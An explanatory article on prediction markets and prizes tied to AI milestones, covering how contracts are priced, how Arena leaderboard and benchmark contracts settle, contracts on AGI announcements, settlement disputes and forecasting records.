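# Prediction markets and prizes tied to AI capability milestones

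## How prediction markets and prizes work

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so an observer can read the price as a probability. An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever first, or best, achieves a stated result. In artificial intelligence, traders now trade contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month, and sponsors promise money to the first team whose program passes a given test. Whoever writes the rules for a contract or prize has to define a capability threshold, a level of AI performance that counts as either reached or not reached.

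### Event contracts and their prices

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell event contracts. According to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a contract usually trades between $0 and $1, a winning contract is worth $1, and a price of 40 cents represents a 40% chance of winning.

Take an invented AI contract: "An OpenAI model will rank first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 December." Arena is a website that ranks language models by asking users to compare their answers. Yes costs 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 45% buys one. If an OpenAI model comes first she collects $1 and is 70 cents up; if not, she is 30 cents down. By her own estimate the average result per contract is

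0.45 × $0.70 − 0.55 × $0.30 = $0.15,

which is half of what she staked. For any belief q and any price p the same sum, q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p, reduces to q − p. A trader who believed exactly 30% would expect to gain nothing, and that break-even point is what people have in mind when they say that a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is only 20% has a trade too. No costs 70 cents, he expects it to pay off four times in five, and his average profit is 10 cents. Purchases of Yes push the price up and purchases of No push it down, until nobody with money to spare finds the remaining disagreement worth a bet.

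An exchange can run these markets without gambling itself. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) described a bank that sells two coupons together for $10, one worth "$10 if rain" and the other "$10 if not rain". Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank risks nothing. If the rain coupon then sells for $3.20, traders put the chance of rain at 32%. In the Arena example, the Yes buyer's 30 cents and the No buyer's 70 cents make up the dollar that one of them will collect. Before fees, traders as a group receive what they paid in.

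A price of 30 cents need not match any trader's belief. Suppose only two people trade, each with $1,000, and one believes the probability is 45% while the other believes it is 15%. Both follow the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule for staking the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At 30 cents, the optimist stakes (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70 of her money, or $214, which buys 714 Yes contracts. The pessimist stakes (0.30 − 0.15)/0.30 of his, or $500, which buys 714 No contracts at 70 cents. The orders match, so the price stays at 30 cents. If the optimist had $3,000 instead, the orders would match at 37.5 cents, even though neither belief had changed. Under this rule, the price is an average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their money, which is useful only if the traders with the most money know the most.

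Trading costs also make the figure less precise. If buyers offer 27 cents and sellers want 33, a website may display 30%, but a trader who believes 45% pays 33 cents and expects to make 12 cents rather than the 15 implied by the displayed price. Somebody who believes 32% has no reason to trade, so the price doesn't reflect that opinion. A contract that settles years from now also ties up the stake until then. Hanson's bank could afford to pay interest on the $10 it held. Where an exchange pays none, a trader will want a bigger discount the longer the wait, which matters more for a contract on AI in 2030 than for one on Sunday's football.

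A contract's resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether the event counts as having happened, and its settlement source is the leaderboard, report, announcement or panel that the rule relies on. Similar contracts can pay out differently if their rules differ, even when they share a settlement source. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two leading exchanges, both run monthly contracts on the top AI model and settle them on Arena's text leaderboard, but Polymarket lists companies and Kalshi lists individual models. In October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*, Google won on Polymarket while every model that Kalshi had listed lost. For December, the exchanges planned to check the leaderboard two hours apart and use different rules for ties. When Polymarket's traders priced Google at 97.25 cents on 24 November, they were betting on its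 place on that leaderboard at a set hour, not on whether it had the best AI overall.

### Real money, play money and no market at all

Journalists and researchers often put four websites under one heading, and the sites work differently.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, oversees Kalshi. The CFTC also oversees the American exchange that Polymarket has run since late 2025, but not Polymarket's international exchange.

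Manifold is also a market where prices move as traders buy and sell, but they use play money. Users can write their own questions, which Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), a magazine essay by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, notes that the real-money platforms do not allow. This is useful for AI because users can post questions about obscure benchmarks or distant dates that might not attract enough traders to earn fees. The drawback is that traders earn only play money for researching the answers.

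Metaculus collects forecasts without a market. Forecasters enter a probability, and the site combines the entries into one figure and scores each person once the outcome is known. A well-chosen scoring rule can provide some of the incentive for accuracy that profit provides on an exchange. The Brier score, a common one, is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 45% has an expected score of 0.45(1 − f)² + 0.55f², which is smallest at f = 0.45, so she does best by stating what she believes.

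Even specialists confuse prediction markets with other forecasting platforms. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to forecast, lists Metaculus among representative prediction markets and says that it, like Manifold, uses virtual currency. Asterisk's author, who used to run Metaculus's technology, calls it "non-market-based", and he is the more reliable source. A Metaculus figure is therefore not "market odds", a rich participant cannot move it by spending more, and nobody can buy a stake there that pays out when a laboratory announces a result. Concerns about traders profiting from an AI milestone apply fully to Kalshi and Polymarket, weakly to Manifold, and hardly at all to Metaculus.

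### Inducement prizes and their neighbours

An exchange pays people for predicting an event correctly, while an inducement prize pays them for making it happen. The sponsor of an inducement prize specifies the result, the sum and usually a deadline. Some contests pay the first entrant to meet a fixed threshold, and others pay the best entry on a closing date. In *Idea Futures*, a 1996 web page, Hanson called an inducement prize an "accomplishment prize" to distinguish it from an information prize, his term for a subsidy to a betting market that rewards whoever first supplies the answer to a question.

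Researchers get funding in several other ways, which differ mostly in who bears the loss when the work fails and who decides how to do it.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who bears the cost of failure | Who chooses the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | An entrant achieves the announced result | The entrants and their backers | The entrants |
| Grant | The funder approves a proposal | The funder | The researcher, subject to the funder's approval |
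| Patent | Customers or licensees pay to use the invention | The inventor and investors | The inventor, who also chooses the goal |
| Recognition prize | A jury honours finished work | Whoever paid for the work at the time | The researcher, with no target from the jury |
| Advance purchase commitment | A supplier delivers a product that meets the buyer's specification | The developer, if the product fails; the buyer shares the risk of weak demand | The developer |

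A grant-maker pays before anyone knows whether the idea works, so it wants to see the plan. Hanson complained that proposals must usually describe in some detail what the researcher will discover and how, even though discovery seldom goes to plan. The sponsor of a prize can ignore the plan, because the entrants bear the cost of failed attempts. A team that only wants money and has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million should spend no more than $100,000 on the attempt, and it needs to have the $100,000 first. Prizes therefore favour teams that already have funds or computers, or can borrow them.

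Like a prize, a patent leaves the risk with the inventor, but no sponsor sets a target. The reward is a temporary right to exclude others, and its value depends on what customers will pay. A patent therefore offers little for an AI result that nobody can sell, such as proof that a model is safe in some respect, whereas a sponsor can offer a prize for anything a judge can check. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel, rewards completed work that nobody specified in advance. Ambitious people may still work partly in the hope of winning one, but they have no stated criteria to work toward.

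The arrangement most similar to a prize is the advance purchase commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a set quantity of any product that meets a specification, at a set price. Donors have used these commitments for vaccines. As with a prize, developers bear the risk that the science fails. But the buyer pays only for units delivered, so developers must be able to manufacture the product as well as demonstrate it. An AI prize can go to a system that succeeds only once, on a single test, even if it costs more than any customer would pay.

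Real schemes mix these types. A sponsor that gives finalists money for computing takes back some of the risk from contestants, and one that requires a particular technique limits their choice of method. Still, readers can classify most schemes with the two questions in the table.

### Two claims, and the point where a bet becomes a prize

Supporters of tying money to AI thresholds claim, among other things, that market prices give the public an earlier or more honest forecast of when a capability will arrive than experts and companies do. Asterisk counts news of when major AI milestones will be reached among the benefits that prediction markets could offer. Prices can provide such forecasts only if people who know something about AI trade and the threshold in the contract tracks the capability that readers care about.

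They also hold that payments tied to thresholds steer research. The attraction, as Hanson said of subsidised betting markets, is that funders can choose the questions without choosing people or methods. The same is true of prizes. In AI, the payment has to be large enough compared with salaries, product revenue and reputation to change what people work on. If it is, it steers them towards the threshold as written, even if the sponsor wanted something else.

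In addition to collecting knowledge, a prediction market can reward effort, as a prize does, if a trader can influence the event. Suppose a laboratory buys 100,000 Yes contracts at 30 cents each on the statement that some AI system will pass a certain mathematics test by June. It spends $30,000 and will receive $100,000 if a system passes. If $20,000 of extra work by its own staff would raise the chance from 30% to 80%, the work would add $50,000 to the expected payout, which is more than the work costs. A $100,000 prize for passing the test would give the laboratory the same reason to do the work.

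Holding contracts differs from competing for a prize in several ways. The laboratory had to pay $30,000 for its contracts. Its winnings would come from traders who bet against the result, and who may not want the test passed or know that they are financing the attempt. Everyone who holds Yes contracts is paid, including people who did nothing to bring about the result. Traders can also buy No contracts, so anyone able to delay the result can profit from doing so, an incentive that no sponsor of a mathematics prize would knowingly offer. The size of the reward depends on how many contracts other people will sell near 30 cents. In a quiet market, an order for 100,000 would push up the price long before it was filled.

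### Where the ideas came from

People have bet on disputed science for centuries. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651 in which physicians outside the medical establishment proposed to divide several hundred hospital patients by lot, treat half of them, and settle a 300-florin bet by counting the funerals on each side. In the autumn of 1988 he had the idea of turning such bets into a standing market, which he called "idea futures". He published it in 1990 as a remedy for an academic system that, in his view, rewarded people for being popular rather than right. Because betting was illegal in most places, idea futures began as a game. By June 1996, Hanson reported, more than 1,500 people were betting play money on over 200 questions at a website called the Foresight Exchange. He thought the odds there were often too optimistic and expected real-money betting to produce much better ones.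 Prizes for machine intelligence date from about the same period. Money was offered from the 1980s for a chess program that could beat the world champion, and from the early 1990s for a program that could pass as human in conversation.

### How large the markets are, and how little of the money concerns AI

Real-money trading on prediction markets has since grown very fast, according to two sources that cover different sets of exchanges. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume* reports $129.2 billion in trading across nine exchanges in October 2026, with Kalshi handling about three-quarters of the volume in the 30 days to 8 November. DeFi Rate also carries promotions for betting apps, so an independent figure is useful. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), using data from the media firm The Block, reports combined trading on Kalshi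 and Polymarket of $53 billion in July 2026 and $47 billion in August, compared with $2 billion in July 2025.

These headline numbers overstate the money involved. The exchanges count each contract at its maximum payout of $1, so a 20-cent purchase adds a dollar to the volume. DeFi Rate reports that volume for the 30 days to 8 November was $137.0 billion by that measure, and that traders paid $31.7 billion, or about 23 cents per contract. Volume can also include the same money many times, because traders can bet it again once a contract settles. Kalshi's 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts settle 96 times a day.

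Sport accounts for most of the trading volume. AI is too small to have its own category in these tables, and the best available measure is the monthly series on the top AI model. DeFi Rate's figures for that series in October 2026 are $4.24 million on Polymarket and just under $0.1 million on Kalshi, together about one dollar in every 30,000 of the month's total. The true share is higher because other AI contracts exist. Many of them would be expected to fall under "Tech", so that category gives a rough idea of how much higher. It took $1.2 million of the $6.8 billion that DeFi Rate recorded over 24 hours in early November, or about one dollar in 5,700. Over the same 24 hours, traders put $63 million through a single American football game, Tampa Bay against Chicago, which is more than the AI series has drawn in any month.

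AI has not shared in the boom either. The series peaked in December 2025 at about $36.8 million, roughly 0.3% of the total Pew Research Center counts for Kalshi and Polymarket that month. By July 2026 the series had fallen to $9.9 million, about 0.02% of a total that had more than quadrupled. The fifteen monthly contests from August 2025 to October 2026 total about $214 million. The Texas Senate race alone drew $460 million in the 2026 midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

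Asterisk gives a much lower figure for AI, $25 million in volume across dozens of markets on which laboratories will have the top models on certain dates. That is hard to reconcile with DeFi Rate's table, which lists $29 million for Polymarket's January 2026 contest alone. The Asterisk essay used a filtered sample that ended in early March 2026, which may explain part of the gap. DeFi Rate's monthly table is later and easier to check, so it seems the better guide. By either source, the volume is tiny compared with what AI companies spend.

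These bets are on which company or model leads a ranking on a given day, so a trader can do well without any view on when AI will be able to do something new. In January 2026 *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence and whether AI will be misaligned. According to the column, such questions tend to be distant, conditional or hard to settle, and the exchanges have little reason to work on those problems while sports betting pays so well.

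## Deciding whether an AI milestone has been reached

An exchange pays according to the contract's resolution criterion, even if traders had something else in mind when they bought. A trader may be right that AI will do a mathematician's work by 2028 and still lose, because the contract depended on a benchmark that nobody ran that year. Similarly, a prize sponsor who promises $1 million for a test score owes the money even if the winning program can do nothing else.

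A price therefore reflects the chance of a payout, which may be some distance from the chance that the capability will arrive. Suppose traders think a capability has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline. If it arrives, they put the chance of a payout at 80%. If it doesn't, they still see a 15% chance, perhaps because a company might exaggerate. The contract is then worth

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.15 = $0.41.

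If the chance of the capability is 40% and the contract trades at 41 cents, reading the price as that chance gives an estimate only one point too high, because two errors nearly cancel. If bad news halves the chance to 20%, the contract falls to 28 cents, and the same reading gives an estimate 8 points too high.

People who write the rules for AI prediction markets and prizes mostly rely on one of five sources to decide whether a milestone has been reached. A good source tracks the capability people care about, is hard to tamper with, and produces a result soon after the deadline.

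| Settlement source | Does it track the capability? | Can someone tamper with it? | Does it settle promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rank | Only relative to rivals, and only for what the voters or tests reward | Yes, where the public votes | Within hours |
| Benchmark score | Well at first, less so once developers train for the test | Developers can train on the answers or pick favourable test conditions | Once somebody runs the test |
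| Human contest | Well for the contest's own task | Hard on the day, though conditions and graders can vary | On the contest's calendar, often once a year |
| Company announcement | Only if the company uses the word as the reader does | The company controls the outcome | At once |
| Expert panel | Potentially best for broad capabilities | Through the choice of members, or their financial interests | Slowly |

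### The monthly contracts on Arena's leaderboard

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. She votes for the better answer, or for a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. From all these votes Arena estimates a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A's answer wins is

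1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

According to DeFi Rate, Google held the top three places on 24 November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539 points, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. Under the rating formula, an 11-point lead means Carbon would beat Argon in about 51.6% of votes, excluding ties. A contract on the top model would pay a dollar for Carbon and nothing for Argon, even though few users would notice the difference between them.

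The votes measure what visitors to one website prefer on the requests they happen to bring, which can differ from what benchmarks measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*, it took first place on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. But Kalshi's contracts for the end of April, May and June all paid out on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, in the version that reasons before answering, so a trader who backed the newer model because of its benchmark results would have lost all three times. The benchmark score and the votes may both have been accurate.

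Arena can also adjust its scores for length and formatting, since voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists. This adjustment, called style control, can change the order of the models. In October 2025 Polymarket ran one contract on the "best" AI model with style control off (reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*) and another on the "top" AI model with it on (recorded in Struct's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31*). Both used the same leaderboard at noon on the same day, so traders had to read beyond the contract titles to know which ranking they were betting on.

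Ties complicate the rules further, because Arena's rank allows for uncertainty in the scores. The site calculates a range around each score, and a model's "Rank (UB)" is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Suppose every score in the November example were uncertain by 6 points either way. Carbon's range would run from 1,533 to 1,545 and Argon's from 1,522 to 1,534. These ranges overlap, so both models would rank first. Neon's range would end at 1,529, below the bottom of Carbon's, so Neon would rank second.

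Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, the exchange checks Rank (UB) at 10 a.m. Eastern time. It breaks ties by the higher Arena score, then by the number of votes, then by the earlier release. In practice, the model with the highest score nearly always wins. No other model's whole range can lie above the highest scorer's, so the highest scorer always ranks at least joint first and then wins the tie-break. Polymarket's December 2026 rules give much the same result by checking rank and then score, including decimals that Arena does not display. If two companies are still tied, the one that comes first alphabetically wins, so Anthropic would beat Google. This last rule is unrelated to AI performance, but it is unambiguous.

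Ties mattered much more in older contracts. The brokerage Robinhood offered a contract on which model would be top at the end of 2025. Under the rules in *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every outcome settled No if there was a tie on Rank (UB). With the invented ranges above, a bet on Carbon would pay $1 under Kalshi's current rule but nothing under the older one.

Kalshi's contract for 2024 referred to Arena's "Elo rankings", which could have meant either a model's rank or its underlying Elo score. On 14 March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 were tied for first place, Kalshi clarified that the rank would decide the outcome. The Manifold question *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* quotes that clarification but uses a different rule, under which tied models would each settle at 50%. Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms cover whether a company has a first-placed model on any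 day before a deadline, and a model that ties with another does not count. Read literally, the terms would deny OpenAI a win even if the only models tied for first place were its own.

In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi won there. DeFi Rate took both results from the exchanges' own data feeds and checked them on 24 November. The split came from a different gap in the rules. It fits Kalshi's published terms, which do not require the exchange to list every model that might win. A trader who correctly predicted that Google would win had no winning Yes contract to buy in Kalshi's series. The same thing had happened in July and September, according to the full record of the two series.

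| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume ($m) | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| Sep 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| Oct 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| Dec 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| Jan 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
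| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.56 |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.90 |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 0.06 |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | None listed | 1.69 |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 0.16 |
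| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | None listed | 0.25 |
| Oct 2026 | Google | 4.24 | None listed | 0.10 |

An extra outcome for unlisted models would close the gap. Polymarket has also run contracts on named models, and Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* tracks one that pays if an unlisted model wins. Without such a contract, prices on the listed models need not add up to a dollar, and nobody can work out Google's chances by adding the prices of its models. A trader also can't safely offset a bet on one exchange with a bet on the other. Someone who buys Yes on Carbon at Kalshi and No on Google at Polymarket loses both bets if Argon, another Google model, finishes first. She can also lose both if Carbon takes the lead between Kalshi's check at 10 a.m. and Polymarket's at noon.

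Leaderboard contracts settle quickly. Robinhood says its *Best AI this week* contract usually pays within an hour of resolution. If Arena is offline when the result is due to be checked, Polymarket waits for it to return. If the site shuts down permanently, Polymarket's December contract pays holders of "Other". Tampering is a more serious worry, because organised voters can push a favourite up the rankings and laboratories can test several versions privately before choosing one to release.

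### Benchmark scores and the conditions behind them

A leaderboard always has a top model, even in a month when no model has improved. A benchmark score can measure progress against a fixed mark, which is closer to what most people mean by a milestone. But some numerical targets can shift. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* terms cover whether a model will reach a stated Arena score, and Arena's formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 50 points to every model's score would leave every predicted vote the same. If Arena recalibrated its scale, a model could cross the threshold without getting any better.

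A benchmark score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that a player has to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains it and runs a prize competition based on it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each state of the game, records earlier moves and sends back its choices. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory.

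Suppose a contract pays "if an AI system scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December". Holders of No could argue that the Standard score is the one that counts, because the foundation treats it as the like-for-like figure. Holders of Yes could reply that an "AI system" includes the software around the model, known as the harness. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, but a score obtained with that software may be closer to what a customer can get from the product. The contract therefore has to specify in advance the harness, the set of puzzles, any limit on spending and the organisation that runs the test.

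Even a fully specified test can contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected edition of its mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Four months earlier, OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

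That is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. A contract with a 90% threshold could therefore have settled No because of the tests, even if a model's programs were correct. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Under Kalshi's Arena terms, revisions made after the contract expires don't count. A similar rule for benchmarks would let traders get paid on time but would make the errors permanent. Waiting for corrections could take a long time; Epoch published its corrected Tier 4 eleven months after the original.

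### Human contests and expert panels

Contests designed for people avoid some of these problems. The organisers write new questions and keep them secret until the contest, so developers cannot train on the answers, and the public already has some idea of what a gold medal means. The rule still has to specify who grades the answers. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators had graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade its own. A contract that required official grading would have paid out only on Google's result.

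A medal is also weaker evidence of general mathematical ability in a machine than in a student. A teenager who can solve Olympiad problems can usually learn other mathematics quickly, but this is much less certain for a program that a company has tuned for competition problems. The annual schedule is another problem, since a system that narrowly misses in July has to wait a year to try again.

One way round the narrowness of any single test is to require several. Metaculus has done this in its question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced, which opened in 2020. A single system has to meet four conditions:

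- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
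- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game, so that nobody can qualify by bundling four specialised programs. This is a thoughtful definition of something broad, but it has become outdated. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. Language models are trained on so much of the internet that almost any current model will have seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it even if it answered every question correctly. A commercial laboratory has little reason to build a special model without those exams, or to spend staff time on a video game from 1984. The question was still open in July 2026. Because a system has to meet every condition, forecasters have to predict when the last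 one will be met, and that may depend on when somebody decides to try.

Metaculus can accept a credible statement from the developers instead of a full public demonstration. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. A panel can consider things the author could not foresee in 2020, such as what an exam result means when the exam is widely available online. But forecasters then have to guess the opinions of people whose names they may not know. Companies have turned to panels for similar reasons. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

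### Contracts on the announcement of AGI

Exchanges have mostly avoided defining AGI by offering contracts on whether a company will claim to have achieved it. The wallet company Solflare offers access to a Kalshi contract on whether any company will do so before 2031. Under the rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must "explicitly state" that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims of an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system do not count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reproduces a narrower contract, which pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. Its rule on evidence is "Outcome verified from OpenAI."

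Polymarket has run similar contracts for single years. Trading volume was $907,000 on the 2024 contract, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, and $358,000 on the 2025 contract, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The main source for settling both was official information from OpenAI or its representative, but Polymarket could also use "a consensus of credible reporting".

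None of these contracts depends on whether a system meets any definition of AGI. When Kalshi's broader contract traded at 73%, traders were pricing the chance that some company would use certain words by the end of 2030. If a cautious company built a remarkable system but described it only as "AGI-level", holders of Yes would receive nothing. The contract could also pay out on a system that most researchers found unimpressive, as long as the company used the required words and at least two of the listed news organisations had covered the company's finances or profile.

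Settling a contract on a company's announcement that it has built AGI has some advantages. Researchers disagree about what AGI means, so a contract that depended on a definition might never settle to anyone's satisfaction, whereas an announcement usually leaves a record. Such a contract may also suit an investor or regulator who wants to know when companies will start making the claim. But a newspaper would be wrong to report the price as the chance of AGI by 2031, because the price reflects the chance of an announcement. The companies that traders are betting on can also decide the result themselves by choosing whether to make one.

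### When the wording leaves room for argument

No settlement of an AGI contract appears to have caused a well-publicised dispute so far, but settlements of contracts on other subjects have, and AI contracts have some of the same ambiguities. In the last week of May 2026 the company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, and it disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* recounts that a student named Hunter Guo saw the disclosure, found the contract still trading and bought thousands of Yes contracts. Polymarket then added a note that news of the sale had to be public by the deadline, and Guo lost $35,000.

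When an AI laboratory tests a model privately, evidence that it reached a milestone can appear long after the test. If a model reaches a required score in December and its developer publishes the result in January, a contract on whether "an AI system achieves" that score by 31 December could reasonably resolve either way. A rule based on the publication date removes the ambiguity, but it shifts the bet from what AI can do to when a company chooses to announce it.

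On Polymarket, a proposed result stands unless a challenger puts up a bond to dispute it (Frances, 2026, *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*). If the dispute goes far enough, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. They need no expertise in the subject. A worse problem, described in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, is that large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on. Kalshi makes the decision itself. Under its amended rules, if missing data or some other contingency makes the outcome impossible to determine, the exchange works out a fair division of the money between the two sides.

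The two systems can settle the same event differently. When the rapper Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show without clearly singing, Kalshi found it too ambiguous to call a performance and settled at the last trading price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 for No. indy100's *Why Cardi B's brief Super Bowl cameo caused chaos in betting markets* (2026) reported that Polymarket at first settled its contract Yes, and traders disputed that too. Exchanges can disagree in the same way about the meaning of "achieve AGI".

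The venture investors at a16z crypto favour having a language model make such decisions. The contract's creator would choose a particular version of a model, write its instructions, and record both on a blockchain before trading starts, so that traders could inspect them and nobody could change them later. The investors argue that a model has no money on the outcome and is harder to bribe than a committee, but they concede that it can make mistakes and that somebody might plant false stories in the sources it reads. Contracts on AI have another problem, because the model's developer may be one of the companies in the bet. A contract on AGI by 2031 would also depend on a model that was several years out of date, and its developer might have stopped running it.

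## Whether market prices reveal AI timelines

Inferring AI timelines from market prices means assuming that some traders know something about AI progress, that they can profit by trading on that knowledge, that the resulting price is close to a probability, and that the contract tracks the capability of interest. How well these assumptions hold depends a good deal on how far away the deadline is.

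### What forecasters have known about AI progress

People inside AI laboratories learn some results weeks before anyone else, and their trades may move market prices. Outsiders must rely on published evidence, and even specialists among them have a mixed forecasting record.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. A reader commented that this meant 5 problems out of 15, and that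 earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the score suggests. In September 2025, the Institute had also reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the actual results. The forecasts were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests computer security skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch guesses that some respondents relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents also underestimated growth in AI revenue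 and overestimated public attention to AI.

A market can forecast accurately even if the median expert is wrong, as long as someone with money is right. Opinions in the Institute's survey differed widely, and the top quarter of superforecasters expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of at least 60% by 2030. The survey's median doesn't reflect how strongly they held that view. On an exchange, they could buy until the price moved, but they would do so only if the trade were worthwhile for them.

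### Why a distant contract can stay mispriced

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain capability arrives within six years. A trader puts the chance at 10% and sees Yes at 15 cents. He thinks Yes is too expensive, so he considers buying No at 85 cents. By his estimate a No contract will be worth 90 cents on average at the deadline, a total return of

0.90 / 0.85 − 1 = 5.9%,

or just under 1% a year. If a government bond pays 4% a year, the same 85 cents would grow to $1.08 over the six years. He buys the bond. The price stays at 15 cents, even if he is right.

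The same comparison shows how far the price must be from his own estimate before he trades. Let q be his probability of Yes and R the amount a dollar in the bond grows to by the deadline, here about $1.27. Buying Yes beats the bond only if Yes costs less than q/R, and buying No beats it only if Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − q)/R. If his probability is 10%, those limits are 8 cents and 29 cents, and he does better with the bond at any price in between. The gap between the limits is 1 − 1/R, or 21 cents, whatever his probability. On a contract with six months to run, the gap is only 2 cents.

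The midpoint of these limits is also closer to 50 cents than the trader's own estimate would suggest. It is 18 cents for a trader who thinks the event is 10% likely, and 82 cents for one who thinks it is 90% likely. Prices for distant events tend to lean towards 50% because the buyer of the cheaper side ties up less money and gives up less interest.

An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on the money it holds, as Kalshi and Polymarket have begun to do for open positions. If an exchange paid 3% a year on the stake while bonds paid 4%, the 21-cent gap would shrink to about 7 cents. The trader might also sell early if other people came to share his view. But then he is also betting on when opinion will change, and he could give up before it does even if he is right about the capability.

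Contracts on very powerful AI have another problem that interest can't solve. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* points out that a market cannot reward a correct forecast if the predicted event prevents the payout. A trader who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has no use for a contract that pays out when it arrives. A trader who expects it to make everyone rich has little use for the contract either, because he would have little need for the winnings by then.

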